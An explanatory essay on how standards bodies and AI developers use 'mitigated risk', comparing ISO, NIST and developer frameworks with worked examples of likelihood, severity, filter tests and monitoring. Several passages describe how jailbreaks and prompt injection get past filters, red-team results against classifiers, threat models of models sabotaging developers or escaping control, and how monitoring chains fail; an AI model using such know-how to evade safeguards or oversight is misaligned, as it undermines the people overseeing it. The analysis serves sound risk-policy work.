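# What AI developers, standards bodies and regulators mean by a mitigated risk

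## Risk, mitigation and the documents that use these words

Companies that build large AI models regularly tell the public that a risk from one of their models "has been mitigated". The risk may be that someone uses the model to plan an attack with a biological agent or to break into a bank, or that the model takes harmful actions nobody asked for. In ordinary English, to mitigate is to make something less bad, so the phrase sounds like a report that the danger has shrunk. Writers in fact use it for five different states of affairs, and a reader has to work out which of them the writer has in mind:

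- Harm is now less likely. The model refuses most requests for help with an attack, say, so fewer attackers succeed.
- Harm would now be less severe. An AI agent with access to a bank account can move only small sums, so a hijacked agent can lose only small sums.
- Someone is watching for harm. Staff or software scan conversations for signs of misuse.
- Someone else now bears the risk. A contract makes the customer who builds on the model liable for what goes wrong.
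- Someone has judged the remaining risk acceptable. A committee has looked at the danger and approved the release.

Any of these can be true without the others. A contract can move liability without changing the number of attacks, and a committee can approve a release without any change to the model. They also require different evidence. A count of successful attacks is evidence of whether harm is less likely, but not of whether a committee met.

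### The documents

The longest documents in which developers make such claims are usually safety frameworks, system cards or risk reports. A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and handling severe risks from its most capable models. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the first such policy appeared in September 2023 and twelve developers had published one by December 2025. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. A system card accompanies a model's release and describes the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it added. A risk report assesses how much danger a developer's models pose at a given date, taking safeguards into account. In a framework, a mitigation is something the developer commits to do, while in a system card it is something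 the developer has done, and in a risk report it is a premise in an argument about how much danger remains.

Launch posts summarize all this in a sentence or two. Standards bodies and legislatures write definitions that developers may borrow or ignore, but legal duties depend on the statutory ones.

### Risk and its parts

Risk is the possibility of harm, and describing a risk requires two quantities. Likelihood is the chance that a given harm occurs within a stated period or number of uses. Severity is the size of the harm if it occurs, for example in deaths or money. Safety engineers have long used both. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, defines risk as a combination of the probability that harm occurs and "the severity of that harm". ISO and IEC, the two international bodies behind most technical standards, publish the guide for people who draft safety standards.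 NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, similarly defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences.

An invented example makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose that people make 1,000 harmful attempts a year with a certain model, that each attempt has a 0.001 chance of ending in serious harm, and that each serious harm costs 100 units (a unit might stand for a million dollars). Then

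expected incidents per year = 1,000 × 0.001 = 1

expected loss per year = 1 × 100 = 100 units.

None of these figures are estimates for a real model. The chance of 0.001 combines three conditions that ISO/IEC separate in their guide: people are exposed to the hazard, a hazardous event occurs, and nobody avoids or limits the harm. For a language model, that might mean the model gives usable help, the user acts on it, and no one steps in.

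The one incident a year expected in the example is an average, and some years would have none. If the attempts are independent, the chance of a year with no incident is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent, even with no safeguard in place.

The second property is that very different dangers can have the same expected loss. If each attempt had only a 0.00001 chance of causing harm, but the harm caused a loss of 10,000 units, the expected loss would again be 100 units a year. A reader who cares about catastrophes would be unlikely to treat the two cases alike. ISO/IEC therefore want anyone who sets a limit on risk to state both the acceptable probability and the acceptable severity.

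A safeguard is a specific measure, such as a refusal, a filter or an access rule, that is meant to lower a risk. Inherent risk is the risk a model would pose without the safeguards under discussion. Because a modern model has several layers of protection, its inherent risk depends on which of them are excluded. If the 0.001 in the example belongs to a model that already refuses crude requests, 100 units is the inherent risk with respect to a new filter, and the inherent risk with respect to the refusals is higher. Developers often reason about inherent risk without using the term. For example, METR quotes Google DeepMind as setting its thresholds at levels of ability where, "absent mitigation measures", a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

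Residual risk is the risk left after safeguards are counted, but definitions differ even within a single framework. NIST's *Framing Risk* uses ISO's definition, the risk remaining after treatment, and adds that this risk falls directly on end users and affected communities. But NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that lists what organisations should do, defines residual risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". If a filter reduces the expected loss in the example from 100 units to 40, the residual risk is 40 under ISO's definition. One reader of the *Core* could also count the 40 as unmitigated, but another could decide that the risk now has a mitigation and report no residual risk. The wording allows this second reading, though it is a poor one.

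### What the standards bodies mean

ISO's general vocabulary for the subject is Guide 73, and later ISO standards repeat much of its wording. The broad term in it is "risk treatment", which the English text of ISS's *risk treatment*, an entry in the online glossary of Serbia's standards institute, gives as a "process to modify risk". Treatment can take seven forms:

1. avoiding the risk, by not starting the activity behind it or by stopping it;
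2. taking or increasing risk to pursue an opportunity;
3. removing the source of the risk;
4. changing the likelihood;
5. changing the consequences;
6. sharing the risk with other parties, for instance by contract or insurance;
7. retaining the risk by informed decision.

Under ISO's definition, a developer has treated a risk if it cancels the release, which avoids the risk, or if it releases the model after a meeting without adding a safeguard, which retains the risk.

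This definition mentions "mitigation" only in a note, where treatments that deal with negative consequences are "sometimes referred to as" risk mitigation, elimination, prevention or reduction. Read literally, the note could cover insurance against a loss, and even a decision to accept the loss, since that too is a way of dealing with a negative consequence. But the other three terms all suggest that less risk remains afterwards, which favours a narrower reading. ISO records the usage without recommending it. A developer that called an indemnity clause a "mitigation" could cite the note, though not with much confidence. The same seven options and the same note recur, with trivial changes, in a second glossary entry that ISS give for information security, so the ambiguity is not confined to one document.

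ISO's *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, contains the general guidelines that go with this vocabulary. It defines risk much more broadly than the engineers do, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where the effect may be good or bad. In its process, risk treatment is a separate step from monitoring and review.

Guide 51 has a different purpose, the safety of products and systems, and a narrower vocabulary. Its central term is "risk reduction measure", an action or means to eliminate hazards or reduce risks. Its examples do not include sharing or retaining risk. The designer identifies the likely users, the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, then identifies the hazards, estimates the risk from each, and reduces any intolerable risk, repeating the process until the risk is tolerable. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept "in a given context based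 on the current values of society". Acceptance therefore determines when the process ends, but it does not count as a risk reduction measure.

ISO/IEC also rank the measures, with inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. They reason that protection built into a product is likely to keep working, while even well-designed guards can fail or be defeated, and users may not follow instructions. They add that information must never replace the other two. For language models, this ranking would put a model that never learned a dangerous procedure above a filter that screens its answers, and the filter above a usage policy listing what customers may not ask. The parallel is loose because Guide 51 is about products such as helmets and floor coverings, and a determined attacker is harder to stop than a careless consumer. The reasoning about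 why guards fail still applies well enough to language models.

The same guide advises against using "safe" as a descriptive adjective, because readers tend to take it as an assurance that no risk exists. It recommends naming the objective instead, as in "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet". Readers may similarly take "mitigated" to mean that no risk remains.

NIST distinguishes mitigation from other responses to risk most sharply. The entry for *risk response* in its computer security centre's glossary lists five responses: accepting, avoiding, mitigating, sharing or transferring the risk. An organisation that has transferred a risk has therefore responded to it without mitigating it. The same glossary defines *risk mitigation* as prioritising, evaluating and implementing "risk-reducing controls/countermeasures", and one version of the entry adds that it is "a subset of Risk Response".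 The glossary of InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, reproduces a stricter passage from NIST's guidance on information security, which reserves mitigation for the portion of a risk that an organisation cannot accept, avoid, share or transfer. For AI, NIST keeps the separation but shortens the list to mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting. NIST is now revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The instruction to do so, in the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025, concerned references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, as the framework now notes, and did not cover these definitions.

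| Source | Main term | Is sharing a risk mitigation? | Is retaining a risk mitigation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide 73 wording, in ISS | Risk treatment | It is a treatment, and the note lets people call it mitigation | It is a treatment, and the note can be read the same way |
| Guide 51, ISO/IEC | Risk reduction measure | Absent from the measures | No; tolerability is the test that ends the process |
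| Security glossary, NIST | Risk response | No; a separate response | No; a separate response ("accepting") |
| AI framework, NIST | Risk response | No; a separate response ("transferring") | No; a separate response ("accepting") |

Much of this disagreement is about whose risk the definition measures. ISO 31000 starts from an organisation and its objectives. If one objective is to stay solvent, then an insurance policy or an indemnity from customers modifies the risk, because an incident would now hurt the organisation less. Guide 51 starts from injury to people and damage to property or the environment, and by that measure the same indemnity changes nothing. In the example, a developer that passed the whole cost of every incident to its customers would cut its own expected loss from 100 units to zero, but the expected loss to everyone together would still be 100. NIST counts risks to individuals,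 other organisations and the nation as well as to the organisation itself. A transfer can move a risk from one of these to another, which is a good reason to distinguish transfer from mitigation.

One argument for using "mitigation" more widely is that sharing a risk can reduce harm. An insurer may demand precautions before it writes a policy, and a customer who bears the liability may supervise the model more closely. In these cases the precautions and the supervision lower the risk, so a developer would have to show evidence of them. When the question is how much danger the public faces, "mitigation" is best kept for actions that lower the likelihood or severity of a harm. Sharing, retaining and accepting a risk are then treatments of risk that each need their own name.

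### 831 mitigations

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, December 2025), the largest inventory of proposed AI mitigations to date, also uses the narrow definition. It defines a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk". The MIT-led group searched 13 documents from 2023 to 2025 for actions that fit this definition. The documents included the International AI Safety Report, NIST's profile for generative AI, a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a California bill that the governor vetoed. The researchers tried using language models as assistants, but the models invented some mitigations and missed or merged others, so the researchers extracted and classified the 831 mitigations themselves.

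| Category | Number | Share | Largest groups within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127), data governance (57), monitoring after release (50) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125), board structure (35) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44), system documentation (37) |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering (38), security of models and infrastructure (32) |
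| Unclassified | 16 | 2% | Quality assurance, strategy and communications |

Only about one in eight of the 831 items is a technical or security safeguard, the kind of measure a lay reader probably pictures when told that a company has mitigated a risk. Nine items are training methods that align a model with human intentions. Most of the rest are things an organisation does around the model, such as testing, keeping records, setting up committees and disclosing information. The items that fitted no category included "avoiding hype" and "testimonies to policymakers".

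These shares describe only the documents in the set, which the researchers chose by judgement, without a systematic search. Two of them, the NIST profile with 203 items and a British government paper with 170, supply 45 percent of the total, so the percentages depend partly on how many items each document's writers chose to list. The set includes no developer's own safety framework. Saeri and colleagues note that how often documents mention a measure does not show how important it is or how many companies have adopted it.

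Their finding about vocabulary is more reliable because it does not depend on the counts. Terms such as "risk management" and "red teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) recur across the documents, but the documents differ on who is responsible, what they do and how that is supposed to reduce risk. All 13 documents refer to risk management. Some define it as a sequence of identifying, evaluating and reducing risks, some add the organisation's rules and culture, and others stress observing the system once it is in use. An earlier MIT report on the same scan gave examples of what had been grouped under this heading: a check on whether a laboratory's safety framework is adequate, a formal method of hazard analysis borrowed from systems engineering, and an update to the questions a buyer asks before purchasing an AI product. The researchers concluded that an organisation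 could do nearly anything that identifies, evaluates or mitigates AI risks and believe, or claim, that it was doing risk management.

### A measure and its effect

By the scan's definition, all 831 of its items reduce the likelihood or impact of a risk. Yet Saeri and colleagues state as a limitation that they recorded the presence of mitigations and did not evaluate whether they work, which they could hardly have done from proposals alone. "Risk disclosure", for example, is in the database because a document proposed it as a way to reduce risk, whether or not any risk fell as a result. Four of the 13 documents do not connect their measures to particular risks, so a reader cannot tell which risk's likelihood or impact to check.

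The standards bodies are aware of the gap between a measure's intended and actual effect. ISO 31000 defines a "control" as a measure that maintains or modifies risk, and adds in a note that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". NIST's glossary entry for *mitigation* gives two definitions, taken from two NIST publications. The first defines mitigation by intention, as a decision, action or practice "intended to reduce the level of risk". The second defines it by effect, as "the temporary reduction or lessening of the impact of a vulnerability", or of the likelihood that someone exploits it. A filter that fails on its first day meets the first definition but not the second. Developers also use the word in both ways. The version of Anthropic's framework that METR quote says the required safeguards "are intended to mitigate risk to acceptable levels", which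 is true whether or not the safeguards succeed.

The invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the developer installs a filter that blocks suspicious requests. It can then truthfully state that a mitigation, in the sense of a measure, is in place, but the following year might go in several ways.

| What happens | Attempts | Chance of harm per attempt | Expected incidents | Expected loss |
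|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 100 |
| Filter in place, but attackers reword their requests and get through | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 100 |
| Filter halves the chance of harm | 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Filter halves the chance of harm, and attempts double | 2,000 | 0.0005 | 1 | 100 |

If attackers get past a filter by rewording their requests, the developer has added a measure without reducing the risk. The filter might still perform well in the developer's tests if the testers used cruder wording than the attackers do. Evidence that a filter blocks test prompts is therefore stronger evidence of mitigation than the filter's existence, but weaker than evidence that harm has become less likely.

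The case of doubled attempts is more awkward because people can reach different conclusions without anyone being wrong. With 2,000 attempts, the inherent risk is an expected loss of 200 units. The filter reduces this to 100 units, the same expected loss the public faced the year before. A developer that compares the risk with and without the filter will report that it has halved, while someone who compares the two years will find no change. This situation is fairly likely because the number of people who use AI models has grown quickly. A claim of reduced risk is therefore incomplete until the developer says what the risk is compared with.

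## Making harm less likely or less severe

Standards bodies agree on two of the five meanings of "mitigated", that harm has become less likely or that it would be less severe. Which one a safeguard can achieve depends on where it acts in the chain of events leading to harm. For example, someone who wants to start a disease outbreak with a model's help has to get access to a capable model, obtain a usable answer and do the laboratory work. The disease then has to spread faster than health authorities can respond. A safeguard that blocks one of the earlier steps makes an outbreak less likely, while a measure that takes effect after the disease is released makes the outbreak smaller.

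### Where safeguards act

Most familiar safeguards make harm less likely. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests. They add filters, usually smaller AI models called classifiers, that check the user's request, the model's answer or both, and block exchanges that look dangerous. Access checks keep some people from using a model at all, or limit its riskier abilities to customers whose identity the developer has verified.

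Developers also protect a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Someone who stole the weights could run the model on their own machines without filters or account checks, so the other safeguards depend on keeping the weights secure. A developer that lets anyone download its model's weights gives up this control, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out in a 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*.

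The measures that lower severity are more varied. A limit on scale caps how much one user or one AI agent can do in a given time, for instance by restricting the number of requests or the size of a payment. Containment means running an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, so that damage inside it does not spread to other systems. Backups and emergency shutdowns help people recover from an incident or cut it short. Public preparedness includes disease surveillance, vaccines and well-defended computer networks, and it reduces the damage from an attack whatever tool the attacker used. ("Containment" also has another meaning in this literature. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a review of twelve frameworks, use it for the information security that prevents the theft of a model.)

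Some safeguards can be said to reduce either the likelihood or the severity of harm, depending on how the harm is defined. Suppose an AI agent can pay bills from a bank account, and the bank limits its transfers to $500 a day. If the harm is any theft, the limit reduces its severity but not its likelihood. If the harm is a theft of $10,000, the limit makes it much less likely, because a thief would have to go unnoticed for almost three weeks.

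### What developers rely on

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) groups a long list of possible safeguards by the claim each would support. For misuse, the three claims are that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will stop or catch those who do, and that the people with access will not use it to cause severe harm. For a model that acts against its developer's wishes, the claims are that it cannot act alone, that it keeps to human values or to its instructions, that overseers would stop it, and that it lacks the access it would need. Nearly all of these claims, if true, make severe harm less likely. A few safeguards, including rate limits, restricted credentials and sandboxing, could also limit the damage, and the claim about monitoring mentions catching users before they reach "an unacceptable scale of harm".

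Two of the measures OpenAI lists are meant to strengthen society's own defences. The company undertakes to contribute to public policy and pandemic preparedness if a model could help create new biological threats, and to contribute to better cyberdefence if a model could automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It lists ways to find out whether refusals, monitoring and access rules work, such as paying outsiders who discover a jailbreak (a way of prompting that gets around a model's safeguards), but it lists no test for its contribution to preparedness.

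Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, states its standard in terms of likelihood. For models that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that a developer argue convincingly that users "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". For models that might sabotage their developer's work, the concern is "higher odds of a later global catastrophe". One of the company's plans concerns severity. If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons, Anthropic will write recommendations for early detection and response and share them with policymakers.

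xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), from the company that makes the Grok models, follows the same pattern. Its safeguards are safety training, standing instructions to the model, filters and tiered access, which together should "inhibit user progress" through the critical steps of an attack. Shutting down a system and revoking accounts appear only among the steps that xAI may take once an incident has begun.

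The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts mitigations into five types in its report series *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. Four of them limit a model's knowledge, its behaviour, which exchanges are allowed, and who can use it and for what purposes. The fifth, "supporting ecosystem" measures, concerns society's defences. For these measures, the Forum expects developers to share information and tools with governments and others "rather than directly controlling societal defenses".

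This emphasis is reasonable, since a developer can retrain its model but cannot run a country's hospitals. OpenAI's framework also tracks a category of harm only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, which leaves little room for recovery. But a safeguard that only makes harm less likely does not limit the damage if it fails, and one developer's refusals do not stop an attacker who uses another developer's model. Public preparedness helps in both cases. Bengio and colleagues list it last among their layered defences, after training, deployment controls and monitoring, and do not discuss it elsewhere in their update. There is a strong case for investing more in preparedness, though the responsibility may lie more with governments than with developers.

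### Equal losses, different years

The invented example of 1,000 harmful attempts a year shows why the difference matters even when the totals agree. If the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one incident in a year = 1 − (1 − chance per attempt)^(number of attempts).

Suppose one safeguard cuts the chance of harm per attempt by 90 percent, and another cuts the loss per incident by 90 percent.

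| Case | Attempts | Chance of harm per attempt | Loss per incident | Expected incidents | Chance of at least one | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new safeguard | 1,000 | 0.001 | 100 | 1 | 63% | 100 |
| Chance per attempt cut by 90% | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 10 |
| Severity cut by 90% | 1,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 1 | 63% | 10 |
| Chance per attempt cut by 90%, attempts grow twentyfold | 20,000 | 0.0001 | 100 | 2 | 86% | 200 |

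Either safeguard reduces the expected loss to 10 units, so a developer that installed either one could say it had reduced the risk by 90 percent. With the lower chance per attempt, about nine years in ten would pass without an incident, but an incident would still cause the full loss of 100 units. With the lower severity, most years would bring at least one incident, each causing a loss of 10 units. A community that could recover from a loss of 10 units but not from a loss of 100 should prefer the cut in severity. If even a small incident is intolerable, the cut in likelihood is better.

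In the last row, the safeguard works as well as before, but people make twenty times as many attempts, so expected incidents rise to two, double the number before anyone installed it. In general, a 90 percent cut in the chance of an incident per attempt keeps expected incidents below their original level only until attempts grow tenfold, and a 99 percent cut does so until they grow a hundredfold.

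Growth on this scale is plausible for attacks that software can repeat. One danger for which OpenAI sets a cybersecurity threshold is that a model would automate existing cyberattacks and increase their volume. The model would then raise the number of attempts while its safeguards lowered each attempt's chance of success.

A single attacker can also try repeatedly. Bengio and colleagues looked at developers' own figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. The success rate had been falling slightly, but attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, a success rate of about 6.7 percent per try would produce this result, since 1 − 0.933^10 ≈ 0.5. A developer could therefore report that its model resists 93 percent of attacks even though an attacker with ten tries would have about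 an even chance of success.

One way to deal with this is to report results by the number of attempts. In one jailbreak test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the attacker gets *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. For indirect prompt injection, where a web page or document that the model reads contains hostile instructions, OpenAI reports an average instead. The share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent, so the share that succeeded fell from 3.77 to 0.21 percent. At the lower rate, it would take about eighteen times as many attacks to produce the same number of successes.

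The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful for jailbreaks. Someone who finds a method that works can reuse it or publish it, and everyone who copies it then has a much higher chance of success per attempt until the developer blocks it. An average taken over a period when no such method was circulating would not reflect this increase.

A developer that claims to have reduced a risk should state which harm it is counting, how many attempts it expects over what period, how likely an attempt is to cause that harm with and without the safeguard, and how large the loss would be. Readers need the number of attempts to tell whether incidents will become rarer, and the loss per incident to distinguish a year of small thefts from a year with one disaster.

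Frameworks seldom supply these figures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) says that the company estimates the severity and probability of harm from several kinds of risk, but its published risk tiers describe what a model can do and contain no probabilities. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether developers state a maximum risk as a probability and a severity, and gave each of the twelve developers less than 25 percent of the available marks. A developer that lacks the figures can still make a narrower claim, such as that its filter blocks 90 percent of the prompts in a named test.

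### Which harms count

Organizations differ in which harms they count. Developers usually promise to reduce "severe" or "catastrophic" risk, and some exclude harms below a set threshold.

OpenAI has two thresholds for how severe a harm must be before its frameworks cover it. The *Preparedness Framework* covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The threshold in the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, is far lower. When OpenAI (2026) announced the newer framework, it said that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

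California's frontier AI law, as published on Counsel Stack, sets its minimum level of harm at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) used its own figure. The company's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (December 2025) adopted California's definition, but the June 2026 version gives no number.

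| Text | People | Money | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | None in the definition |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or losses | Single incident; the definition "includes" such risks |
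| California statute | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Single incident, of one of three listed kinds |
| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths | Over $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction, or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure |
| xAI, December 2025 | California's figure | California's figure | Covers other risks as well |
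| xAI, June 2026 | No figure | No figure | "Significant or severe" outcomes |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No figure | No figure | Plain meaning, "such as existential threats" |

The three kinds of incident in the California statute, which xAI quotes in full, are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

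An attack that killed 500 people would fall below the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* but well above the one in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI could truthfully say that it had minimised the risk of "severe harm", as the older *Preparedness Framework* uses the term, but that claim would not cover such an attack. The financial thresholds are even further apart, at hundreds of billions of dollars in the *Preparedness Framework* and $1 billion in the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

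An incident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would count under California's definition but not under the figure in OpenAI's newer document, which mentions only fatalities. The difference may just be loose drafting, because the same document says that OpenAI's "systemic" risks include the catastrophic risks defined by the statute. Both texts set their thresholds for single incidents, so none of a thousand separate $10 million frauds would come near the floor, even though together they would cost $10 billion.

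In a footnote, Anthropic says that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and that it addresses statutory thresholds in separate documents. For new biological and chemical weapons, it also specifies events with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A plain-meaning definition doesn't exclude a terrible event for falling one death short of a threshold, but two careful readers could disagree about whether it covers an attack with 5,000 deaths.

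A company that sets a high threshold for severe harm may still address smaller harms. OpenAI says that its safeguards also address many harms below its threshold, and that it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. But a threshold does change what "reduced" means. If better hospital care cut the deaths from a certain attack from 3,000 to 900, the attack would no longer meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Severe harm would have become less likely by that definition, even though the attack was as likely as before and would still kill 900 people.

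### How well filters work in tests

Researchers have published before-and-after measurements for only a few safeguards, including filters. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) describe the simplest recent design in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*. Jev is a model that answers a yes-or-no question with a probability, in this case the probability that a prompt is harmful. The researchers placed it in front of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and blocked every prompt that scored 0.5 or more. They used 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 450 prompts from XSTest, of which 200 are unsafe and 250 are safe but sound alarming.

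With the filter, the number of harmful prompts answered fell from 527 of 720 (73.2 percent) to 17 (2.4 percent). Refusals of safe prompts rose from 1.2 to 10.8 percent. One of the safe prompts refused was "What is suicide?", which Jev scored at 0.59.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tried a tiered version that blocked only prompts scoring 0.9 or more and let through those scoring below 0.3. For prompts in between, the language model wrote an answer, which Jev then judged.

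| Set-up | AdvBench prompts answered | Unsafe XSTest prompts answered | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 349 of 520 (67.1%) | 178 of 200 (89.0%) | 3 of 250 (1.2%) |
| Input filter | 2 of 520 (0.4%) | 15 of 200 (7.5%) | 27 of 250 (10.8%) |
| Tiered filter | 3 of 520 (0.6%) | 37 of 200 (18.5%) | 10 of 250 (4.0%) |

The tiered version refused fewer safe questions but answered more unsafe ones, so neither set-up is better on both measures. The size of the improvement also depends heavily on the test set. The plain input filter cut answers to AdvBench prompts by more than 99 percent, but cut answers to unsafe XSTest prompts by about 92 percent. A developer that published only the AdvBench result would be reporting an accurate figure, but the filter would look more effective than it does on XSTest.

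The result has two further limits. The researchers counted a prompt as answered if the reply contained no typical refusal phrase, but when one of them read 40 such replies to harmful prompts, six were harmless. More importantly, the prompts came from fixed collections and nobody reworded them to get past Jev, so the test only measured how the filter handles people who ask plainly.

Anthropic has tested its filters against people and programs that try to get past them. Its first "Constitutional Classifiers" learn from examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that reviews such systems, these filters cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86 percent on an unfiltered model to 4.4 percent. They also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points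 and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the successor classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, against human attackers. Anthropic invited people to look for a single method that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever a method worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as complete as an unguarded model's.

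| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, judging requests and answers separately | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Newer design, judging each answer together with its request | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Cheaper two-stage version of the newer design | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |

The rate fell by about half, from one discovery in roughly 53,000 queries to one in 113,000. Because a working method can spread, counting discoveries is more informative here than counting blocked prompts. The comparison is rough because the discovery counts, two and five, are small, the earlier and newer designs guarded different models, and the rewards and questions changed for the two-stage version. Cunningham and colleagues add that expert testers outside the reward programme found methods that worked universally against the two-stage version,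 though only with substantial effort.

The final system adds a check on the model's internal activity. It flagged 0.05 percent of production traffic, and in more than 1,700 hours of testing nobody found a method that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. It also needed about one fortieth of the computing power that the original version of the newer design used. This is the best published result of the group, but it covers only weapons questions.

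xAI's figures show how much a filter's score depends on the way people ask. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the input filter missed 3 percent of restricted biology requests and none of the restricted chemistry requests. When testers added prompt injection, it missed 20 and 12 percent. The company's framework of December 2025 made it a condition of release that a model answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. A miss rate of 3 percent fits comfortably within that limit and a rate of 20 percent does not, although the two measures differ, since the model may refuse a request that the filter has missed. The June 2026 framework no longer contains the condition.

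Results for chat do not carry over to agents either. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives violation rates of 0 to 2 percent for harmful requests in chat, including attempted jailbreaks, but 30 percent on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents. On a biosecurity test by the company LatchBio, Grok 4.6 was the only system to score above 50 percent both at refusing disguised hazardous tasks and at completing routine biological work, according to a post by xAI. A model that refuses nearly everything dangerous in one test may do much worse when the danger is harder to recognise.

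None of these percentages can be used as the chance per attempt in the arithmetic above. They describe prompts that researchers chose, and an answer to a harmful prompt is still several steps from an injury. OpenAI built its safety benchmarks for GPT-6 Astra from cases that earlier models handled badly, and ran them without its production filters. It similarly warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The rates may be too high for ordinary users and too low for a determined attacker with many tries.

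## Monitoring counted as mitigation

Besides using filters, which act before the user has an answer, developers can let an exchange go ahead, watch what follows and step in if it looks dangerous. They count this kind of monitoring among their safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists it alongside alignment (getting a model to behave as intended), sandboxing and "blocking safeguards". ISO 31000, however, makes monitoring a separate step from risk treatment.

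ISO and AI developers use "monitoring" in senses that overlap only partly. In ISO's process, an organisation monitors its own risk management to check whether its controls still work and whether its risks have changed. AI developers mostly monitor users and models. A monitor that cuts off a dangerous conversation would probably qualify as a control in ISO's sense because it modifies the risk, but one that only keeps a record would not, at least not directly.

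OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) makes a similar distinction. According to the paper, alignment makes harmful actions less likely, security measures limit what an AI system can reach or affect, and monitoring "detects and allows us to respond to concerning behavior". Whether monitoring reduces harm therefore depends on the response.

### From watching to preventing

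For monitoring to prevent a loss, the event has to be visible, which means that it leaves a trace where the monitor looks. The monitor then has to pick it out from all the ordinary activity. A person or a program has to respond, and the response has to come before the harm. Stolen weights break the chain at once, because the developer sees nothing of their use. In general,

share of harm prevented = share of events visible × share of those detected × share of those that get a response × share of responses that come in time.

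If each of the four steps succeeds 90 percent of the time, monitoring prevents 0.9^4, or about 66 percent, of the harm. The expected loss in the invented example would then fall from 100 units to about 34.

The next table uses the example's 1,000 attempts a year. "Detected" here covers visibility as well.

| Case | Attempts detected | Attempts stopped in time | Expected incidents | Expected loss |
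|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Monitor detects 90%, nobody intervenes | 900 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Monitor detects 90%, staff stop half of those in time | 900 | 450 | 0.55 | 55 |
| Monitor detects 90%, staff stop all of those in time | 900 | 900 | 0.1 | 10 |

A developer could truthfully advertise a 90 percent detection rate in all three cases with monitoring, even though the expected loss ranged from 10 to 100 units.

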